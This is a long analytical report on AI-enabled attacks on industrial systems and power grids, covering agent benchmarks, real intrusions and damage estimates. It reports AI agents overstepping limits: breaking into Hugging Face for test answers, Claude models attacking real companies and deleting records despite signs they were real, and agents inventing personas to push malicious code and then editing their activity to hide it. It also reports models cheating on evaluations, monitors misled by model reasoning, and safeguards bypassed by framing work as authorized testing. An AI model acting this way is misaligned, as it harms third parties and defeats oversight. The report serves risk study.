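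Secrecy was also never much protection against simple attacks. A utility whose controllers are online with default passwords would gain little by hiding its engineering drawings. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security company Finite State, told Alspach that many attacks on industrial systems require nothing new, and that AI mainly lets attackers carry out more of them, faster. The July 2026 attacks on American water utilities fit that description, since they took little knowledge of pumps or valves.

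## Tests of AI agents on industrial equipment and simulated networks

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how well AI agents could act on industrial equipment or move through a simulated network. The results ranged from about one step in seven completed to full success. Both the models and the tests differed. Some testers connected the agent directly to a controller, while others made it cross an office network first, and they defined success differently.

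### From the office network to the machinery

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing or testing attacks and defense. Its industrial range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on a control system. A larger range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In both, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, the network contains flaws for it to find, and nobody defends it. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the last step, but AISI also counts how many steps each run completes.

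AISI's researchers reported their first results in March 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

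In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, but it could not finish Cooling Tower. That failure is weak evidence about its industrial skills because, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on the range's ordinary information technology (IT) sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

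A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a later version of the same model can change the results without a new release. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and if the Cooling Tower runs were independent, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But those runs do show that an agent can complete the whole attack chain on that undefended network, which no model had done before.

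An attacker could improve the odds by spending more. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress on the corporate range when it reached that limit. Raising the limit takes money but no technical skill. An attacker could also run the agent repeatedly. AISI's ranges don't penalize the agent for setting off alarms, but on a real network each failed attempt might alert someone.

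AISI has not prominently reported a newer Cooling Tower result since May. It said then that it was developing new ranges with active defenses, which would much better indicate how an agent would perform against a well-run utility. In July, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that exploits a flaw in the test can complete a step without the skill being measured, so some scores could be too high.

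Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company and defense contractor, recorded the fastest result when it tested leading models on operational technology (OT) in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They had no prior knowledge of the systems and adapted when something blocked them. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that the models also manipulated physical equipment within the 16 minutes, but Townsend gives that figure only for reaching the network.

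The agents were far quicker than the attackers of the Polish heat-and-power plant, who spent about a week exploring its network. But those attackers were trying to avoid detection, and they were inside a working plant rather than a network set up for a test.

Booz Allen's perfect score may mean that the agents were very good or that the scenarios were easy. The weight it deserves depends on how many attempts the agents had, whether anyone was defending, and how closely the laboratory resembled a real plant. The models were also probably newer than the ones AISI tested in the spring, and the company may have given them better tools. An earlier Booz Allen report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), argues that testing a model alone understates the danger, because the risk comes from the model together with its harness, tools and freedom to act. In CritBench, ready-made tools greatly improved the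 agents' scores on live devices, which supports this argument.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in its findings. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a new addition to the company's line of AI security products and reports that, in the company's own tests, its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent. Customers have more reason to buy if they believe that AI attackers are formidable and that Booz Allen can stop them. Both findings may be true, but they need confirmation from someone with less at stake.

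### An agent connected to a controller

PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, leaves out the office network. The agent started with a network connection to a programmable logic controller (PLC) and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full. The researchers described the process to the agent and let it check the state of the process as it worked, but did not tell it which protocol the controller used, which stored values mattered or how to do the harm. The agent had an hour and 100 actions to put the process in the harmful state and keep it there for 30 consecutive seconds.

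The controllers were commercial products from four manufacturers, but the tanks and heaters attached to them were simulated. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of four controllers and four processes, 240 runs in total. Zhou and colleagues first checked that each process stayed out of the harmful state for an hour when nobody interfered. They also checked that a script written with full knowledge of the controller could cause the harmful state, so no agent failed because its task was impossible. A separate program scored the runs from independent records rather than the agents' own claims.

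| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
| --- | --- |
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Disturbed the process for five seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate of 31 percent mostly reflects which models the researchers chose. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but on all three attempts with only nine of them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came next with 15 successes, and the other three models had between five and nine each. Refusals counted as failures, so some of the difference between models may come from their safeguards.

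In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller, and all but two of those runs involved the same two controllers. On one, agents usually failed to find the right service. On the other, they always found it but usually could not get it to return data. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini ever got past this stage on either controller.

A utility would be wrong to rely on unusual equipment for protection. In a further 60 runs, the researchers used a software controller with a single common protocol, and every agent got as far as changing a value that the process uses. The two controllers were difficult mostly because communicating with them required the right software, which a specialist would have to set up only once. Agents that could read data could almost always change it. Only five runs ended after a valid reading but before a change to a relevant value, partly because the researchers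 had deliberately left the controllers open to changes.

GPT-5.5 failed to finish Cooling Tower but succeeded in most of its PLCBench runs. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but these results fit what happened to Mythos Preview, which struggled with the computers it had to get through to reach the machinery. For these models, reaching a controller may have been at least as hard as misusing it. If so, network segmentation protects a utility more than unfamiliar equipment does.

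### Why an accepted command is not yet harm

In 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the process uses but could not keep the process in the harmful state, because the controllers corrected the change as they would any disturbance. If someone turns up the heater on a tank, for example, the controller measures the rising temperature on its next pass and turns the heater down again. The agent therefore needs a change that the control program will not cancel and whose effect lasts.

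One simulated process had four connected tanks. The agent had to make one tank very full while keeping another about half full, but a change that affected one often affected the other. Agents changed a relevant value in 33 runs and succeeded in 11 of them. In most of the other 22, they never disturbed the process for as long as five seconds.

The two processes that involved heating were easier to disturb but hard to keep in the harmful state. Of 70 runs in which agents changed a relevant value, 65 disturbed the process and 39 succeeded. In one of these processes, an automatic cutoff forced cooling if the temperature rose a little above the harmful range, so raising it too far could end the harmful state. In the other, the temperature and the amount of liquid had to be high at the same time, and the control program counteracted rises in the liquid level.

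When the researchers let agents see more measurements from inside the process, the share of runs that succeeded after the agent changed a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 percent. The extra measurements made no difference to how often agents found the controller or read its data. This is some of the clearest evidence that live data makes an attacker who already has control more dangerous, even though it was of little use for getting in. A utility that lets an AI read detailed measurements should therefore be especially careful about who can send commands through the same system.

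"Sustained physical impact", the paper's term for success, can mean something fairly mild. In the simplest process, it meant keeping a tank more than 85 percent full for 30 seconds. Automatic protection started at 90 percent, and nothing overflowed or broke. Zhou and colleagues did not study equipment damage, effects on a whole plant or the response of human operators. The runs lasted about half an hour on average, and an operator might have noticed something in that time, particularly during the many failed attempts to communicate with the controller.

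In one respect, PLCBench was harder than a real attack. Its rules did not allow agents to manage the controller itself, for example by stopping it, which is how the attackers at the Polish plant shut down a turbine. An intruder who only wants to interrupt service may not care about holding a tank at a particular level. PLCBench measures precise misuse of a process, which is closer to what Stuxnet did than to the attacks that have interrupted electricity.

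The results also don't apply directly to a power grid. A tank's controller keeps correcting the level, but a breaker that opens usually stays open until someone or something closes it, so an agent would not have to keep overriding the control program. The main obstacles, neither of which PLCBench tested, would be the operator, who could close the breaker, and the rest of the grid, which may not need that line.

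### Agents working with people

In other tests, people did more of the work. The security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to a different controller model. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes interactive sessions in which Claude had reference files, analysis tools and a live controller to test its code on, and could ask a researcher for help. The attack counted as successful if it ran the attackers' own code on the new controller.

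Claude succeeded, but it needed a lot of guidance from the researchers, who steered it out of dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied technical context. In one session, it misread the controller's software and produced an attack that did not work. The final stage took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. When the researchers then tried to extend the attack to give themselves lasting control, they disabled the controller.

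The cost is tiny compared with a specialist's salary, but it leaves out the researchers' time and skill. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported the findings on September 1, so newer models might already need less help. The lesson from the disabled controller may hold for longer. Disabling a controller might suit a saboteur, but someone who wanted to control a process or stay hidden would have lost access and probably exposed the intrusion. To avoid that, attackers need a spare controller of the same model to practice on, as the makers of Stuxnet needed centrifuges.

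After a cyberattack, defenders often have only a written description of what happened, and they must rebuild the attack before they can check whether new protections would stop it. *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, describes an agent meant to speed up this work. The agent, called ALOHA and built on Claude, rebuilds attacks from instructions in plain English.

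The team tested ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant in the summer of 2025. It rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, which the laboratory estimates would normally take weeks. The test measured whether the agent could reproduce an attack that someone had described to it, not whether it could plan one. The agent also had ready-made tools for acting on the network. When one of these failed during a run, Claude switched to another known technique that did the same job, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

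The time saved is the laboratory's own estimate, because nobody timed people doing the same job for comparison. The estimate is plausible, though, because much of the work is translating a description into many small actions and fixing errors, which AI does quickly. An attacker could save time in the same way by using AI to repeat an attack from a published account. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which was already well behind the leading models when Anthropic published its account of the test.

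In 2025 an AI agent from the company Alias Robotics finished in the top ten of an industrial security competition run by Dragos, which offers a rough comparison with human specialists. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* says the agent still had limits in work lasting several days. The account comes from the agent's maker, and contest puzzles are generally better defined than the problems in a real plant.

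### Models that anyone can run

Developers lose most of their control over a model once they release its weights. Open-weight models trail the leading models, so utilities have some time to prepare before models with similar capabilities are released this way.

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was about as good at short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer ranges, it performed about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI was not sure whether open-weight models stalled on the ranges because they lacked hacking skills or could not keep a long plan going.

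Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that same month and planned to make it open-weight within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments. The testers gave Kimi K3 a foothold in The Last Ones, with no defenders. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs.

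Kimi K3 did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. In a test of 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, it never exploited one to run its own code, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would find those models less helpful than these scores suggest.

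On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 in AISI's April results. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about five months before Kimi K3, which fits AISI's estimate of the gap. If the same gap applied to industrial attacks, an open-weight model able to finish Cooling Tower might appear around the end of 2026. This is only a rough guess, because the Kimi K3 assessment did not include Cooling Tower and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

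PLCBench suggests a wider gap between open-weight and closed models for work on controllers. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in only five of its 48 runs, compared with 38 for GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time. DeepSeek V4 Pro never got a valid reading from two of the four controllers, which accounts for 24 of its failures. It disturbed the process in 20 runs but held the harmful state only in the five that succeeded. But not every closed model did well. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only eight runs.

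Low prices partly compensate for lower success rates. At the prices AISI used, a full run of the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and on a monitored network each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice.

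The gap may also be closing on other measures. In one update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, the highest attack score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. But the score covers attacks on ordinary networks, and not every Chinese model is open-weight.

### Newer models and ordinary computer systems

Most of the models in these tests are no longer the best available. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI added stronger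 restrictions and monitoring in response.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, solved 34. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. The tests it named included finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox and other software.

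These results mainly concern software, so they are better evidence about getting into a network than about misusing a pump or breaker. They still matter for infrastructure, because Mythos Preview failed in April to get past the office computers in front of the machinery. A model that gets through those computers more reliably would reach industrial equipment more often, even if it knew no more about engineering. It is harder to estimate how much better it would then do with the equipment, since GPT-5.5 already succeeded in most of its PLCBench runs.

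### Results and common limits

| Test | Access at the start | Anyone defending? | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling Tower, AISI | Foothold on a simulated network | No | Finishing all seven steps | Three of ten runs for the best model |
| PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues | Network connection to a real controller | No | Holding a simulated process in a harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 of 240 runs; 38 of 48 for the best model |
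| OT laboratory tests, Townsend | A compromise at the edge of the network, in the 16-minute case | Unclear | Meeting the objectives of eight scenarios | All met |
| Controller adaptation, Forescout | Live test controller, reference files and a researcher's help | No | Running new code on the controller | Succeeded, but a later attempt disabled the controller |
| Water plant simulation, PNNL | Description of an attack, and ready-made tools | Defenders could improve protections between attacks | Rebuilding the attack | Done in three hours |
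| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI | Foothold on a simulated corporate network | No | Finishing all 32 steps | One of ten runs |

All of these agents began with something a real attacker would have to obtain, whether a foothold, a connection to a controller or a working attack to copy. The success rates therefore apply only to the part of an attack that comes afterward. If an agent had a 20 percent chance of getting from the internet to a utility's controllers and an 80 percent chance of misusing them once there, it would succeed 16 percent of the time. A better score on PLCBench could raise that to 20 percent at most, while better network segmentation could lower it by much more than four points.

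The lack of active defenders probably makes most of the scores too high. A real utility might disconnect a suspicious computer or change a stolen password, and the agent would have to start again. Booz Allen's 95 percent figure suggests that countermeasures designed for AI attackers can help a great deal, but the company chose both the attackers and the defenses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI had models look for mistakes in the settings of its own cloud platform, which is a working system with real protections but runs no industrial machinery.

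Other features of the tests make the scores too low. Testers limited the agents' time or computing budgets, and most used models that their developers have since surpassed. AISI says the simple harness it uses for its shorter tasks understates what models can do. A government could give an agent a much better harness, a copy of the target's equipment and experienced engineers to help when it got stuck. That kind of help made a large difference in the Forescout test.

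The testers also gave the agents their goals, so the results are evidence about misuse, not about what an agent would do unprompted. In one AISI exercise, though, agents went beyond their simulated networks and acted against real organizations.

None of these tests involved nuclear command, a weapons store or a working power grid. A realistic test for a utility would need a staffed control room and crews who could drive to a substation, because control room staff and field crews ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

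## AI in real intrusions

By December 2026, investigators had described several cases in which AI did much of the work of breaking into real networks. None of the public accounts shows AI cutting off electricity, damaging machinery or reaching a weapon. The best-documented attempt to get from an office network to industrial equipment, at a Mexican water utility, failed. In separate cases, AI models broke into outside companies during security tests, although their testers had not meant them to.

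### The water utility in Monterrey

The utility supplies water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the attacker broke into 11 Mexican government organizations in the same campaign, between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files in late February and asked Dragos to help with those about the utility.

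Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and refine the hacking tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote, named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", and revised when part of it failed. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, which came from public sources, but concluded that AI had cut days or weeks of programming to hours.

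In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connects industrial systems to office computers, recognized what it was for and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the utility's OT any other way.

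This was still misuse, because a person had broken into the network and told Claude to explore it, but Claude chose the industrial target. The people who blacked out parts of Ukraine had set out to attack the grid. A thief looking for personal records might never notice a utility's control systems or know what to do with them, but an AI may suggest targeting them.

It is unclear how close the attacker came to doing physical harm. The server's software can both monitor and control equipment, and its login page required only a password. A correct guess might have given the attacker control of pumps, depending on what the utility had connected to the server and which commands it allowed.

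Dragos wrote that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own, and that the models then available added no new industrial hacking abilities. Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so it has little reason to play down the threat. WaterISAC, the water industry's threat-sharing center, reached a similar judgment in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, describing AI-enabled attacks as faster but not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. Dragos published its report on May 6, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and developers have released considerably stronger models since then.

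### The warning about Siemens controllers

Three months later, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI directly against industrial controllers (PLCs). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, covers controllers made by Siemens, whose equipment Stuxnet also targeted. The agencies released it on August 19, according to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*.

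The hackers were looking for poorly protected PLCs on the internet and using AI to write scripts that looked like ordinary monitoring tools. These scripts could read and change a controller's data and program. The agencies listed energy among the six industries the hackers targeted most. Some of the targeted PLC models were safety controllers, which the Triton attack also targeted.

The agencies documented no damage. They listed injuries, broken equipment and interrupted services as possible results, and judged that the hackers were probably studying their targets and testing their scripts to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

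However, the agencies reported that the hackers had both read data from controllers and written data to them. The attacker in Monterrey did not get that far. But as in PLCBench, changing a value doesn't necessarily affect the machinery.

The agencies did not name the hackers, say how many organizations they had reached or explain how investigators knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have withheld this to protect their sources, but outsiders have to take their word about AI's role. Their account is plausible, because models had already written working code for industrial devices in tests. AI may have made little difference in attacks on the easiest targets, such as the American water systems attacked in July.

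### What the agents entered in Taiwan

The Israeli security company Dream, which uncovered a July 2026 campaign by AI agents in Taiwan, wrote that the attacker was scanning a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies "in parallel" for weaknesses (quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*). Some accounts give the impression that the agents broke into these organizations. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, wrote that the campaign "moved into" them.

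Scanning a system means checking it for ways in, which an attacker can do from outside. The public accounts therefore don't establish that the agents entered the regulator or the energy companies, and they contain no evidence that the agents reached a power plant's controls. The regulator doesn't operate reactors, and Taiwan had shut down its last reactor in May 2025.

The agents got into government office systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. The records came from the justice ministry, Reuters reported in Ynetnews' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026).

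Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies using both manual work and AI agents. MODA's monthly security bulletin, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), reports that the attackers stole data from cloud services and exploited existing weaknesses in some websites. The campaign did not produce a surge in reported incidents. The bulletin lists 145 for July, 38 percent fewer than a year earlier, and 62 of the 145 came from exercises.

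It is less clear how much the agents did without help. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". The attackers used two free harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, and got around the models' safeguards by describing the work as authorized security testing. Several agents worked together, looked up new techniques during the operation and corrected some of their own mistakes. But Dream wrote that such a system needs careful adjustment to its task, and the ministry's account includes manual hacking. SecureWorld's headline, *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, therefore overstates how autonomous the attack was.

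Dream reconstructed the campaign from nearly 1,400 files found in an online archive and declined to share the data with Reuters. Agents' files about their own work can be wrong. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude sometimes told the hackers it had obtained passwords that didn't work. Taiwan's confirmation makes the basic story credible, but the exact numbers depend more on Dream's account.

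Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group. It found messages in simplified Chinese, which suggests a connection to mainland China. The Taiwanese government said only that the attack came from overseas.

### Newer campaigns

Cases published in October and November suggest that one person can now run an operation that might once have taken a team. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. In Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on November 4, one operator used 12 AI agents to target organizations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The operator did not necessarily break into these organizations, so the number of countries may overstate the operation's success.

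The case closest to a military target comes from Tajikistan. Disrupts' *Silent Lynx uses AI agent to raid Central Asian rail networks* reports that a hacking group used an agent powered by DeepSeek to break into rail and defense infrastructure, according to the security company CloudSEK. The case is poor evidence that AI can get into a weapons store, because the article relies on CloudSEK's own announcement and "defense infrastructure" could include an office email server.

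AI's role can be even harder to judge. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes attackers who took full control of 25 servers in four countries, then concentrated on three in an environment affiliated with the US government. The company called the campaign AI-assisted because it found Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and an AI hacking tool on the attackers' systems. The presence of these tools is good evidence that the attackers had AI available, but weaker evidence that they needed it.

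### The agent that went looking for answers

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody had told it to attack the company. Two models powered the agent, one already public and one that OpenAI described as more capable. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, according to PBS.

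Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, according to a summary by IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator. The agent had also used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on other online services. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face found evidence that it had tampered with Hugging Face's public models and datasets.

Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the case illustrates "the problem of misspecified goals". An agent that gets credit only for finding an answer may treat stealing it as a solution. That would explain the break-in without assuming that the agent was hostile to Hugging Face or had any plan beyond the test.

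### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three similar incidents and later a fourth. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it had been given access by mistake. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of all four incidents.

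| Model | What it did to real systems | What it did as signs emerged that they were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
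| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' goals or judgment.

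By September Anthropic had changed its mind, largely because of experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real.

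Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it called biased reasoning. This explanation is more convincing than the July one, which relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Both are partly right, though, because the models could not have reached these companies without the mistaken internet connection and would have left them alone if their judgment had been better.

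Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The company had run the models without the safeguards that ordinary customers' versions have, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

### Fake identities on GitHub

A test by the UK's AISI produced more deceptive behavior. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people or organizations that AISI had not authorized. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and in one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

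In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI's test therefore showed concealment and cooperation, which Anthropic had not found in its four incidents. Both appeared mostly with one of the same models, and both still served the assigned task.

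AISI attributed the behavior mainly to persistence on a difficult problem. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted task. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed properly. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were affecting real people.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September, so this behavior is not limited to one developer's models. Incident counts do not show whose models are safest, because the developers ran different tests and may not have searched their records equally thoroughly.

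### Capability and intent

The evidence that AI can break into computer systems is strongest for office networks and ordinary online services. AI agents have found weaknesses, written working tools, stolen passwords and taken data from real organizations. Many of the weaknesses were simple. Anthropic said that in the three incidents it described in July, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit any complex vulnerabilities.

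This matters for the grid because most attacks on it have begun in an office network. But the record contains little about the later steps. There is no published case of an AI agent keeping power off while engineers tried to restore it, or of an AI intrusion reaching nuclear command.

The cases are weaker evidence of what an AI might choose to attack. In Mexico and Taiwan, people had decided to break into organizations, and the models in the test incidents had been told to hack something. The cases show that agents sometimes ignore the limits of their task when those limits get in the way of finishing it, but not that an AI doing office work at a power company would decide to cause a blackout.

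That could be dangerous at a utility even with no attacker involved. Suppose an agent at Alder Road, the invented substation, needs one more reading to complete a maintenance report. It finds an engineer's saved password and logs in to the control network with it. If it then restarts a device to get the reading, it could interrupt protection or cut power. No public incident has followed this pattern, but the OpenAI agent also used exposed passwords to look for something it needed.

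Newer models may behave better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going beyond its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the models took such actions in its simulations only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings weren't real.

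AI supervision may not catch the remaining cases. Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, and some would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did reliably catch these behaviors, but a utility would be unwise to rely on a second AI that judges the first mainly by its explanations.

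### Attacks that nobody has recognized

Many of the known campaigns came to light because the attackers were careless. Gambit recovered the Mexican attacker's files, Dream found an online archive, and VULONE's researchers found an exposed server. Another operator's agent scanned 460 targets and broke into three organizations before accidentally leaking sensitive files, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). More careful attackers are probably missing from the record. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the Taiwan attack was "the first one we've heard about."

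Victims may notice an intrusion without learning that AI was involved, because a stolen password works the same way whether a person or an AI uses it. AI companies can sometimes spot misuse of their own services, but not of open-weight models running on private computers. Investigators could tell that a language model had probably written one of the scripts used in Poland, but outsiders can't tell whether AI played any part in stopping the British generator.

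Victims can also miss the intrusion. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed that Claude had been in its systems. Anthropic also missed the fourth incident at first, because its review of about 141,000 test records had left out the set containing it. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Other biases make AI attacks look more impressive than they are. Security companies get attention for describing the "first" attack of some kind, and a campaign that breaks into three organizations is more newsworthy than its hundreds of failed attempts. Since most failures go unreported, the public cases don't show how often AI intrusions succeed.

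These gaps probably hide more data thefts and network footholds than blackouts. Customers notice when the power goes out, but an agent that copied a utility's network diagrams and left might never trigger an investigation.

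## Estimates of how much damage an AI-enabled attack could do

No AI system is known to have cut off anyone's electricity, so damage estimates have to start from imagined attacks. Researchers typically pick a level of loss, work out how large a blackout would cause it, and then ask what an attacker would need to cause one that size.

### A $100 billion blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), by Matthew van der Merwe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion in economic damage. By its estimate, that is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

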